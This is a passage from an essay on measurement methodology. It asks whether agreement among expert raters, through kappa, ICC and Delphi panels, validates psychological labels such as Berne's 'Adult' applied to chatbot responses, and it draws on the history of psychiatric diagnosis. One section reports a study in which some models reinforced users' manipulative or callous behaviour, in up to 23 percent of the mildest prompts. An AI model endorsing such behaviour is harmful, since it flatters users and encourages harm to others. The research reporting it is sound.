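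Next, the researchers write a coding manual, which defines each category and gives clear and borderline examples. Take the response "I see why you're upset. You should have kept the receipt. Which shop was it?" The second sentence sounds like a Parent and the third like an Adult. The manual has to specify whether raters label sentences, whole responses or conversations, whether one item can have two labels, and, if it can't, which label to choose when two fit.

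Raters should practise on transcripts that don't count towards the result. Kumar and colleagues note that coders in communications research usually train until they reach a minimum level of agreement. Training makes ratings more consistent, but raters may also pick up the trainer's habits. The researchers should therefore report how much training they gave and how the manual changed during it.

The raters need to know the theory, but ideally they did not all learn it in the same place. In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, an editorial about expert panels in medicine, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) warn that panellists with a common background can produce an artificial consensus. Raters should also have no stake in the result, a condition that small studies often fail to meet. All three of Kumar and colleagues' experts were co-authors, and one had trained with another.

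*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists what researchers should report when experts jointly assess patients. The list includes the experts' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and training, the response format, whether the experts first judged each case alone, and how they settled disagreements. Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 published studies against the list and found that most did not report inter-rater reliability.

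Before raters see the transcripts, the researchers remove model names and other identifying details, shuffle the order, and withhold their hypothesis and any existing labels. Otherwise, a rater who thinks of one company's chatbot as cold may rate its transcripts as cold because they expect it to be. People who use chatbots every day may still recognise a model from its headings and the phrases it often uses. Asking raters at the end to guess which model wrote each response gives a rough idea of how well the blinding worked.

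Raters also need the option "none of these fits". If they have to choose between Parent, Adult and Child, they will probably put a recipe for lentil soup under Adult, because its tone is neither scolding nor helpless. Two experts could agree on hundreds of such responses without recognising anything that Berne would call an Adult. A separate "can't tell" option is also useful, because it distinguishes unclear transcripts from unsuitable categories. If raters choose "none of these fits" for a third of the responses, the scheme doesn't suit the material, however well they agree on the rest.

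Each expert then rates every response alone. The researchers save these ratings and calculate agreement from them before anyone discusses a case.

### What discussion and Delphi rounds do to agreement

Discussion can improve ratings. When Eijsbroek and colleagues checked those 30 studies, one author rated all of them and a second author examined six. After discussing their disagreements, they changed 23 of the first author's ratings (19 percent), mostly from "sufficiently reported" to "insufficiently reported". Without the second author, they would not have found that the first had been too generous. But if they had reported only their agreement after the discussion, it would have looked perfect and hidden their initial disagreements.

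The Delphi process is a more formal way to reach agreement. According to *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, Dalkey and Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary, which may include the median rating, the spread and some of the comments, and the panellists answer again. The handbook describes this feedback as critical to reaching consensus. Because the panellists never meet, a forceful or famous member can't dominate the discussion.

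The final agreement in a Delphi study is hard to interpret because the questionnaire is, as Nasa and colleagues describe it, "explicitly designed to generate agreement, not merely to measure preexisting opinion". In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, a three-round Delphi study, the number of statements on which panellists disagreed fell from seven to two, and kappa rose. The statement with the most disagreement in the first round had full agreement by the third. Two panellists skipped the second round, and since both disagreed with one of the statements, their absence made agreement on it look higher than it was.

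Panellists can change their answers for good or bad reasons. *(Con)Figuring out influence*, a Delphi study of decisions in emergency departments, mentions panellists who realise that someone else has thought of a more relevant issue, and others who wrongly assume that the majority must be right. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the final ratings alone.

Suppose six of ten therapists label a transcript Adult in the first round, and three of the other four switch to Adult after seeing the result. The panel now has 90 percent agreement. That would be good evidence that the transcript strikes trained readers as Adult if all nine had chosen the label independently, but only six did. Researchers can still use the panel's final label, which may well be the best available, but they have to estimate reliability from the first-round labels. They should also report how many panellists changed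 their minds or dropped out, and which items divided the panel at the end.

How much consensus a panel finds also depends on how consensus is defined. When a Delphi panel drew up DELPHISTAR, a reporting guideline described in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, consensus on an item required at least 75 percent of respondents to choose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. The review *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison of three scales by Lange and colleagues, in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale with a 75 percent cut-off produced the least. Researchers should therefore choose the scale and cut-off before they see any ratings.

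### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of responses to which two experts give the same label. The trouble is that two people who use one label nearly all the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert kept using the labels at the same rates but ignored the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

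Consider an invented example. Two experts each sort the same 100 responses from a chatbot into "Adult" and "not Adult".

| | Expert B: Adult | Expert B: not Adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: Adult | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Expert A: not Adult | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 88 + 2 = 90 of the 100 responses, so the raw agreement is 90 percent. Each expert uses "Adult" 93 percent of the time. By chance, both would say "Adult" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.49 percent of responses and "not Adult" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49 percent, so the expected chance agreement is 86.98 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23, which means the raw agreement is less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

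Yet both raters will say Adult if asked for the chatbot's dominant mode. They agree poorly on single responses. Of the 12 responses that at least one of them labelled "not Adult", only two got that label from both. If the researchers want to know when the chatbot stops being Adult, perhaps because they suspect that angry users bring out a Parent, these ratings will help little.

The estimate is also imprecise because few responses fall outside the main category. Even if all 100 responses are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for this kappa is roughly −0.1 to 0.6.

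Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is a fair measure here. If the experts had agreed on Adult for 45 responses and on not Adult for another 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out two objections. Experts may both say "Adult" most of the time because most of the responses really are Adult, and kappa gives them no credit for recognising this. Some critics also reject the way kappa models chance, because real raters don't guess on every case.

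Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and is about 0.89 for the invented table. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applied both statistics to clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters diagnosing avoidant personality disorder, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.858. AC1 generally stayed close to the raw percentage agreement, while kappa varied with how common the diagnosis was.

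The objections to kappa are reasonable if the question is how often two experts will choose the same label. For the chatbot, we usually want to know whether experts can tell Adult responses from others, and a sample with very few non-Adult responses provides little evidence of that. Kappa is low here partly because the experts did badly on those few responses, and partly because there were so few. Switching to AC1 would not supply the missing evidence. The best remedy is a more varied sample. If that isn't possible, researchers should publish the full table so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

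The same problem is worse when experts compare whole models. Suppose the two experts also rate ten chatbots and name Adult as the dominant mode of every one. Observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100 percent, so kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero. The label might be true of all ten chatbots, but it doesn't distinguish between them. To find differences, the researchers would have to compare something that varies, such as the share of Adult responses when users are angry.

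### More than two raters, and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and unordered categories. With three or more raters, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group uses each category. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which generalises Fleiss' kappa, advises checking kappa for each category separately, because a single overall value can hide a category on which raters hardly agree.

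If the categories have an order, such as "not at all", "slightly" and "very" empathic, a weighted kappa gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. The common quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

For numerical ratings, such as warmth from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

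ICC = variance between transcripts / (variance between transcripts + variance between raters + leftover variance)

This is the version for absolute agreement. The version for consistency leaves out the variance between raters, so it ignores differences in how strict they are. Suppose one expert rates the warmth of four transcripts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The second expert's ratings are always one point higher, so the consistency ICC is 1, but the absolute-agreement ICC is only about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them shows that some raters score systematically higher than others. Neither version can detect an influence that pushes all the raters the same way.

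Researchers also have to say whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of many. For *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of emotional speech recordings, the ICC was 0.751 for a single judge and 0.99 for the judges' average. Both figures are correct, and the second is higher because individual judges' errors largely cancel out in the average. Someone who plans to use one therapist as a rater should look at the single-judge figure.

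An agreement coefficient is more informative than a word such as "good" or "substantial". The SUBESCO paper counts an ICC from 0.60 to 0.74 as good and cites Koo and Li for its guidelines. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* also cites Koo and Li, but calls values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate.

An ICC can also show whether a feature of behaviour distinguishes models from one another. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, analysed records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as fixing software and answering research questions. Their ICC compares models instead of transcripts, and gives the share of variation in a feature that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. A label that every model receives equally often would score about zero. Only 79 of 318 features met all three of their criteria: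 an ICC of at least 0.10, stability within tasks and consistency across tasks.

### Agreement in published studies

The study by Kumar and colleagues shows how well experts can agree under fairly good conditions. Two senior communications professors and a junior scholar independently rated 200 text conversations using 21 questions from four rating schemes, such as whether a response expressed warmth. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings. The median weighted kappa was 0.58, and values for individual pairs and questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

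The experts agreed most about things that a reader can point to in the text. The median kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether they explored the other person's experiences, but only 0.29 for whether the response communicated an understanding of those experiences. Experts should therefore agree more about "asks for missing facts" than about "is in the Adult ego state", even if they know exactly what Berne meant. Some of the questions also overlapped. In one scheme, experts separately rated how far a response would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted and so on. For eight of the nine questions in that scheme, an expert's other ratings predicted more than 90 percent of the variation in the answers, so experts who agree on all nine are agreeing on far fewer than nine separate things.

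Kumar and colleagues consider their agreement figures a lower bound, because the experts had almost no joint training for the task. But two of the experts had worked together before, which may have raised agreement. People wrote all the supportive messages, so experts might agree more or less about messages from a chatbot.

In one of the four collections, the people seeking support also rated the responses. On the six questions where a comparison was possible, the median kappa between their ratings and the experts' was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained raters. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated the ratings of both the support-seekers and the untrained raters, which would increase the agreement between them. Even so, experts who agree moderately well with one another may not agree with the person receiving support, and high agreement alone does not make a rating valid.

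*The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of one label dominating every model's responses. Henestrosa and colleagues wrote 192 prompts in which a user describes manipulative, self-centred or callous behaviour and asks for approval. The prompts reflect the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Four models responded, and a fifth, GPT-4o, labelled each response as a refusal, reinforcing, corrective or ambivalent, with no option for "none of these fits". Henestrosa and colleagues acknowledge that the four categories may not cover every kind of response.

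The judge labelled 90.36 percent of the responses corrective, with rates for individual models ranging from 82 percent for Llama 3.3 to 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the mildest prompts, Qwen3-Next reinforced the user's behaviour 23 percent of the time, while Claude never did.

To check the judge, three people labelled 55 responses that five older models had given to the same prompts. The judge had assigned each of its four labels to about 14 of these responses. The annotators were a psychologist who specialises in the Dark Triad, the supervising professor, and the master's student who led the study. They received written guidelines and five practice cases, and worked independently without knowing the judge's labels. All three agreed on 28 of the 55 responses, or 50.9 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.526, and kappa for the individual pairs ranged from 0.463 to 0.623. Because the sample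 was balanced across the four labels, an uneven distribution can't explain the modest kappa values.

On three responses, each annotator chose a different label. Henestrosa and colleagues dropped these and compared the judge with the majority label on the other 52. The judge matched 43 of them, or 82.7 percent, with a kappa of 0.768. If we count the dropped responses as misses, agreement falls to 78 percent. The judge's kappa is higher than that of any pair of annotators, but this doesn't show that the judge is a better rater, because a majority label from three people is more stable than one person's label, and the comparison left out the responses that divided the annotators most.

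The judge's errors mean that the main result, 90 percent corrective, may be too high. The majority of annotators called 20 responses reinforcing, but the judge recognised only 14 of them. The judge called 12 responses corrective, and the majority disagreed about four of those. However, 12 cases are very few, and all the corrective responses in the sample came from the mildest prompts, which are probably the hardest to classify.

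Henestrosa and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the responses from the main study. It agreed with GPT-4o on 88.7 percent of them, but kappa was only 0.574 because both judges used "corrective" so often that they would agree about 73 percent of the time by chance. Of the 120 responses that at least one judge labelled ambivalent, both gave that label to only 35.

Agreement was lower still in the study of AI agents. Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to mark which of ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning or retrieving information, appeared in each step of an agent's work. One person did the same for 56 steps from eight runs. Pooled over all categories, kappa was 0.30. It was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and −0.16 for evaluation. The person marked memory-related behaviour in 13 steps and the model in none. Neither used "learning",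 so its kappa is undefined.

Only one person labelled steps for comparison, and only 56 of them, so the values for single categories could easily be far off, and we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first. The model labelled 22 of those steps as planning, twice as many as the person did. It then labelled 947,383 steps, and Zhao and colleagues used the results to build a trait called "planful". The share of an agent's behaviour that the model labelled as planning was very stable, with a reliability of 0.96 between random halves of the runs. The model therefore seems to apply the label consistently, but people may not agree that those steps are planning. If it overcounts planning equally for every agent, comparisons between agents could still be sound. To check this, several people would have to label enough steps from each agent to show whether the model overcounts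 planning more for some agents than for others.

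## What agreement among experts supports and what it leaves open

Suppose eight therapists from different training institutes each label 200 varied responses alone, without knowing which model wrote them, and their kappa is 0.75, as good a result as anyone could hope for. The researchers can then report that trained readers can apply "Adult" consistently to a chatbot's responses, which is nearly all that is needed to support the descriptive claim. Readers who were guessing would not agree this often, so something in the text must be guiding all of them.

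Experts can also support the definition behind the label. Before anyone rates a response, the researchers draw up a list of possible signs of the Adult and ask experts whether each sign belongs to it. Psychologists call the result content evidence. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, calculate it with Lawshe's content validity ratio:

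CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts, and nₑ is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If nine of ten therapists call "asks for missing facts" essential to the Adult, its ratio is 0.8. If only four call "writes in full sentences" essential, its ratio is −0.2 and the researchers should drop it. The minimum ratio for keeping an item depends on the size of the panel.

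Experts may need less knowledge of psychology to agree about content than it seems. Milano and colleagues had ten graduate students in psychology judge how well the items of two personality questionnaires fitted the five main traits. They also had language models match items to traits by comparing the meanings of the words. The students did better on the questionnaire that describes behaviour, and the models did better on the one made up of short descriptions such as "talkative". Since a program can do part of this task by comparing word meanings, a high ratio shows that an item's wording matches the definition, but not that the signs occur together in a chatbot's responses.

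### Why two experts can agree and both be wrong

The kappa of 0.75 does not show what the therapists based their judgments on. If experts instead rated how Adult each response is from 1 to 7, the variance in ratings across responses would have up to three sources: the construct itself, shared rater bias, and independent error. Shared rater bias is an influence unrelated to the construct that pushes all raters the same way, such as a tendency to rate calm prose higher. Independent error is what remains, such as one rater's lapse of attention.

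In an invented case, the construct accounts for 0.10 of the variance in each expert's ratings, a shared bias from the prose for 0.60, and independent error for 0.30, and the three are uncorrelated. Two experts' ratings share both the construct and the bias, so they correlate at 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70, and most of that agreement comes from the prose. Each expert's ratings correlate with the construct at the square root of its share of the variance, which is √0.10, or about 0.32.

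Researchers often average more ratings to reduce noise. With five experts, independent error falls to 0.30 / 5 = 0.06 and the total variance of the average falls to 0.76. Reliability rises to 0.70 / 0.76, or 0.92, but the average's correlation with the construct rises only to √(0.10 / 0.76), or 0.36. Even with a thousand experts it would stay below 0.38, because averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

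If we swap the shares of construct and bias, the agreement looks exactly the same:

| | Mostly shared bias | Mostly construct |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of construct, bias and error | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of one expert with the construct | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Reliability of five experts' average | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of that average with the construct | 0.36 | 0.89 |

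Researchers who have only the ratings can't tell how much of the agreement reflects the construct and how much reflects a bias the experts share. They can calculate an upper limit on validity. If experts' ratings correlate with each other at 0.70, one expert's ratings would correlate with the construct at only √0.70, or about 0.84, even without any shared bias. Low agreement therefore counts against a label, but high agreement is compatible with almost any degree of validity up to the limit.

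A bias that is the same for every response doesn't change any of these correlations, although it does shift the chatbot's average score.

A second panel with different habits would help expose the shared bias. If the two panels' biases are unrelated, ratings by experts from different panels have only the construct in common, so the correlation drops from 0.70 within panels to 0.10 between them. But suppose that 0.40 of the 0.60 due to bias comes from calm prose, which impresses both panels. The correlation between panels would then be 0.50, and the researchers could easily mistake it for confirmation.

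### Where shared bias comes from

Shared training is the most obvious source. Therapists who learned transactional analysis from the same textbook have the same picture of a typical Adult and look for the same signs. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, an older lecture on diagnosis, warns of "concept-driven perception", in which clinicians' concepts shape what they notice. The researchers can reduce this bias by recruiting widely, but they can't remove it, because therapists must know the theory to qualify for the panel.

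A fixed list of categories also produces agreement. Raters who have no better option may all put a recipe for lentil soup under Adult, and kappa does not show that the right label was missing from the list.

Fluent, human-like prose is harder to deal with because it is part of what therapists are judging. They have learned from human clients to treat calm, articulate speech under provocation as a sign of coping well. If that rule fails for chatbots, therapists who apply it will agree with each other while making the same mistake.

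Finally, raters may know the model's reputation. A therapist who has read the published psychiatric assessment of Claude Mythos Preview may recognise the model's style and give a similar verdict. The two verdicts are then not independent, even though the therapist worked alone.

### When panels from rival schools disagree

Suppose three panels of experts rate the same 100 transcripts, in which users shout at a chatbot and it responds with calm lists of options. A panel of transactional analysts calls the chatbot's dominant mode Adult. A panel trained in attachment theory calls the chatbot avoidant because it stays away from the users' feelings. A psychodynamic panel calls the behaviour intellectualisation, a defence mechanism in which a person escapes a feeling by treating it as an abstract problem. Within each panel, the raters agree with a kappa of 0.80.

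All of these labels can be correct as descriptions, because the panels noticed the same calm lists and labeled them differently, much as a botanist calls a tomato a fruit and a cook calls it a vegetable. But a kappa of 0.80 can't be a reason to prefer one school's label, since the other schools have the same kappa.

The two labels lead to conflicting predictions. Intellectualisation is a reaction to feeling, so the chatbot's responses should become more abstract as users become more upset. An Adult chatbot should stick to the facts of the situation however upset the user is. Researchers can test this by varying the amount of distress expressed in the same request. If the responses don't change, the psychodynamic panel's label has failed a test that the transactional analysts' label has passed, even though the kappas are unchanged.

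The labels also conflict as explanations, because intellectualisation requires the model to have a feeling, or something that works like one, to defend against, and the Adult does not. Both explanations could be wrong, since post-training may simply have rewarded the model for writing lists.

Two panels from the same school can disagree more directly. If the manual allows one label per response, and one panel labels a response Adult while the other labels it Parent, then either at least one panel has misapplied the manual or the two have read it differently. Psychiatrists were in roughly this position half a century ago.

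### The precedent from psychiatry

Psychiatrists once agreed too rarely for their agreement to be taken as evidence of validity. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of diagnostic rules, studies from 1949 onwards found that two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than they would by chance. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* reports that first admissions for schizophrenia were about 50 percent more common in the United States than in England and Wales, while first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis were nine times as common in England and Wales as in the United States. These gaps could reflect differences in the patients or in how psychiatrists diagnosed them.

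As part of a larger US-UK project, Kendell and his colleagues (1971) showed videotaped interviews with three American and five English patients to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. For some patients, the two groups' diagnoses differed greatly. The American concept of schizophrenia was much broader. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and substantial parts of mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

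Shared training had evidently shaped the diagnoses. Psychiatrists in one American hospital could have agreed perfectly on who had schizophrenia without discovering that their concept was unusually broad, because all the colleagues they consulted used the same concept. Comparing the two groups could not show whose concept was better, either. *The psychiatric interview* reports that the project reduced the difference in diagnoses by giving both groups a standard interview and shared criteria. Different shared criteria would have increased agreement just as well.

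Spitzer and Fleiss reviewed the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis in 1974 and considered only kappa values above 0.7 satisfactory. No value in the first column below meets that standard. In 1980 the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III, gave explicit criteria for every disorder, and its field trials reported much better agreement. The comparison comes from *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026).

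| Diagnosis | Spitzer and Fleiss | DSM-III field trials | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (depression) |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

The DSM-5 trials found agreement about as low as it had been before DSM-III. But the researchers rated a kappa between 0.40 and 0.59 as "good", a range that includes the 0.57 that Spitzer and Fleiss found unsatisfactory.

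Critics of DSM-III argue that even its high kappas did not show that its categories were valid. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* says that the task force behind the manual knew this but lacked information about what could validate the categories, so it left validation for later and hoped that better reliability would lead to it. Robins and Guze had already suggested in 1970 checking whether a disorder runs in families, follows a characteristic course, responds to particular treatments and shows up in laboratory tests. Each of these checks can contradict a diagnosis on which every psychiatrist agrees.

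*Psychiatry's contribution to the public stereotype of schizophrenia* makes the harsher criticism that the search for agreement changed what schizophrenia meant. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had considered certain subtle disturbances basic to the illness, but a clinician could recognise them only by closely following how a patient thought and spoke. The kinds of hallucinations and delusions that Kurt Schneider listed were easier to identify, because a patient either reported them or did not. As psychiatry came to value reliability above all else, these symptoms came to dominate the criteria, probably in part because raters could agree on them.

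If this history is right, researchers who study chatbots face the same temptation. A researcher who removes every sign with a low kappa may end up with a highly reliable count of questions and still present it as a measure of the Adult.

Recent data suggest that the reliability problem is not solved either. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, using a list of 30 disorders. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that lets each rater judge only some of the cases. Two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent expected by chance. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly better than beginners.

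The doctors gave the expected diagnosis in 94 percent of their assessments of a bipolar case, but in only 37 percent for one schizophrenia case. They often mistook schizophrenia for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder. Boberg and colleagues had written most of the cases to fit the official criteria and chosen the expected diagnoses by consensus, so they treat these diagnoses as points of comparison rather than "a definitive ground truth". The agreement on the bipolar case shows that doctors and case writers apply the criteria for bipolar disorder in the same way, but it doesn't show whether those criteria pick out a single illness.

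### Agreement when the raters are models

Researchers increasingly use language models as raters because the models can read thousands of transcripts cheaply. These raters often agree closely. But repeated runs of the same model are like one therapist rating the same transcripts several times, and different models may still share biases.

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, had two models look for cognitive distortions, or biased patterns of thought, in messages people had written to therapists. In GPT-4's most consistent setting, its labels agreed across five runs with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78. One message came from a mother whose five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. In that setting, GPT-4 labelled the message "personalization", taking undue responsibility for events, in all five runs. The related model GPT-4o, given the same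 instructions, found no distortion in any of its five runs, so at least one of the models was consistently wrong about this message.

Sharma and colleagues offered further evidence for GPT-4's labels by training a smaller model on them. It predicted new GPT-4 labels better than a model trained on human labels predicted new human labels, which shows that GPT-4's labels follow a more regular pattern. But a model can learn consistent mistakes as easily as consistent correct answers. Sharma and colleagues then asked three psychology experts to compare the two sets of labels on 101 messages where they differed, without saying which set was which. The experts split about evenly between the two sets, and agreement among the experts was low (kappa = 0.20). Sharma and colleagues concluded that the check could not prove or disprove the validity of either set. The kappa is low partly because messages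 on which earlier labels differ are likely to be hard to label.

In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote first-person accounts of a workday, most of them while playing a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three models then rated the accounts on a standard ADHD scale from 0 to 36. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.90 over 3,473 accounts, but Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues write that this "does not establish construct validity", because the raters might share the same biases.

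They therefore asked five psychologists to rate 20 of the accounts without knowing which character had produced them. The psychologists' intraclass correlation was 0.92, and their average ratings agreed with the models' averages at 0.95. This makes a bias peculiar to language models less likely. Psychologists and models could still share a bias, for instance if both gave high scores to any account that mentioned lost keys and missed deadlines. The sample also made high agreement easier to reach, because twelve of the 20 accounts came from characters at the two extremes, and an intraclass correlation rises when the things rated are very different. With so few accounts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.95 runs from 0.57 to 0.99.

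Model raters can also disagree badly. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 openly available models with various instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to create 880 raters. They rated 189 interviews with people who had already filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variance in summed symptom scores, and stable differences between the people explained 10.5 percent. On average, two raters that both ranked people reasonably accurately gave opposite screening decisions for 40 percent of them.

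Most of this is disagreement between raters rather than shared bias. Some models rated nearly everyone as more depressed than other models did, which a researcher who compared several models would notice. A researcher who used only one might trust it wrongly because its scores were consistent. Each rater's scores for the eight symptoms were closely related (median internal consistency 0.91), but the more consistent raters were hardly more accurate (a correlation of 0.02 across raters). Lin's explanation is that a model can base all eight scores on one overall impression, whether that impression is right or wrong.

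Lin also found signs of shared bias. When each rater had to select as many people as the questionnaire had identified, pairs of reasonably accurate raters disagreed with each other on 18 percent of participants and with the questionnaire on 24 percent, so they must have differed from the questionnaire on some of the same people. Raters also flagged talkative people more often than those people's questionnaire answers predicted.

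Raters whose scores stayed similar when Lin reworded the instructions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71 between stability and accuracy. Unstable scores are therefore a good reason to distrust a rater, but choosing the most stable version of each model was no better than using a sensible default. Lin's largest model had 21 billion parameters, and none of the models reasoned in writing before answering, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

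### When trained judgement is the best criterion available

Defenders of the panel can reply that trained judgement is the best evidence available for some constructs. Psychiatrists, for example, diagnose depression without a blood test. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, notes that when psychologists check a measure against a criterion, the criterion is often a human or expert judgement. If agreement among trained people is such weak evidence, then much of clinical psychology is in doubt, as well as psychological descriptions of language models.

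This is a good reply for constructs that consist in how something strikes people. If practically every reader finds a response warm in tone, no hidden fact could show that its tone was cold. Agreement is then part of what the construct means, as well as evidence for it. But the best judges of warmth may not be specialists. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, experts who agreed moderately with one another hardly agreed with the people who had received the support. And "sounds Adult" is a descriptive claim, so in this form the reply establishes only what the panel had already supported.

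The reply is less convincing for a claim about what the chatbot will do, because the best available measure can still be a poor one. The invented experts whose ratings correlated with the construct at 0.32 would be no more accurate if theirs were the only measure. Therapists on a chatbot panel also usually don't learn whether their labels were right, whereas a therapist who misjudges a client may find out over the following months, when the client gets worse or a treatment fails.

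Researchers can supply some of this correction by testing judgements made with little information against judgements made with more. Low and colleagues do something similar when they try to predict, from the first quarter of a crisis counselling conversation, whether the counsellor will mark the person as being at imminent risk of suicide. That risk is easier to judge towards the end. The prediction is still checked against a person's judgement, but it can turn out to be wrong. For a chatbot, some therapists could read the first three exchanges and predict how it will respond when the user becomes abusive, while others rate only its actual response.

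The same test can show whether training matters. If untrained readers, or a simple count of questions, predict the later ratings as well as the therapists do, then the therapists' expertise adds nothing for this purpose. If the therapists do clearly better, their judgement deserves some trust even where there is no other criterion to check it against.

### Checks a panel can run

Researchers can check a panel for some kinds of shared bias before anyone studies the model. The most direct way is to mix control transcripts into the material without telling the raters. To test whether calm prose affects the ratings, the researchers could rewrite responses that scold the user in the chatbot's usual even style, and rewrite factual responses as blunt fragments. If the therapists label the polished scolding Adult and the blunt facts Parent, they are rating the style. Transcripts of human customer-service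 staff following a script would show whether the therapists also see an Adult when someone else has chosen nearly all the words.

Another control would be to have the therapists label conversations from the users' messages alone. If these guesses match their usual labels, the usual labels depend on the situation as well as on the chatbot. Lin ran a similar test, giving model raters only the interviewer's side of each conversation. A typical model still gave a randomly chosen person with a positive depression screen a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Interviewers' follow-up questions reveal something about the answers they have just heard.

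When researchers assign a character by prompt, they know which character the ratings should identify. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues worded the instructions for each ADHD level in three ways. The assigned character accounted for 89.5 percent of the variance in the model raters' scores, and the wording accounted for 0.6 percent. This is stronger evidence than the raters' agreement, because raters who responded only to something like fluency would not have recovered the levels. For a chatbot, researchers could prompt the same model to be Parent, Adult or Child, add some responses with no role instruction, and have a blinded panel rate the whole set.

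Installed characters may repeat words from their instructions, which makes them easy to spot, so the researchers should remove or forbid these words. The characters can also fade. Over 18 turns of neutral conversation, the average rating of the high-ADHD characters fell by 3.5 points and that of the moderate ones by 2.4. The correlation among the model raters also fell, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. This doesn't necessarily mean that they had become worse at rating, because characters that grow more alike are harder to tell apart. A panel that passes this check can recognise an installed Adult. This leaves open whether the model is an Adult without the instruction, but at least its default responses are now being compared with clear examples of each mode.

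Researchers can also give the same transcripts to panels from rival schools and ask each panel to label the model's behavior. Before seeing how the model behaves in new conversations, each panel should write down what it expects if its label is right and which result would count against the label. The researchers can then tell which labels differ only in name and which lead to different predictions.

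One of the rival frameworks should be a placebo. The researchers could write a careful manual for the four temperaments that ancient medicine attributed to bodily fluids (sanguine, choleric, melancholic and phlegmatic), with definitions and borderline cases, and train raters to use it. Some agreement would be unsurprising, since "choleric" and "scolding" describe similar text. But if kappa is as high for the temperaments as for the ego states, the therapists' agreement is no reason to prefer transactional analysis to the four temperaments.

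## Clinical interviews with language models

No published study appears to have put the question in the opening example to a panel like this, asking several experts to name a model's dominant mode independently and reporting how far they agree. The nearest examples are narrower. Henestrosa and colleagues' three annotators labelled single responses, and the five psychologists in *Stable Personas* rated characters that the researchers had assigned by prompt. People have instead interviewed models as a therapist would interview a client. In 2026, a psychiatrist found Claude Mythos Preview to be in fairly good psychological health, and a team in Luxembourg got three rival chatbots to describe their training as a traumatic childhood.

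### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

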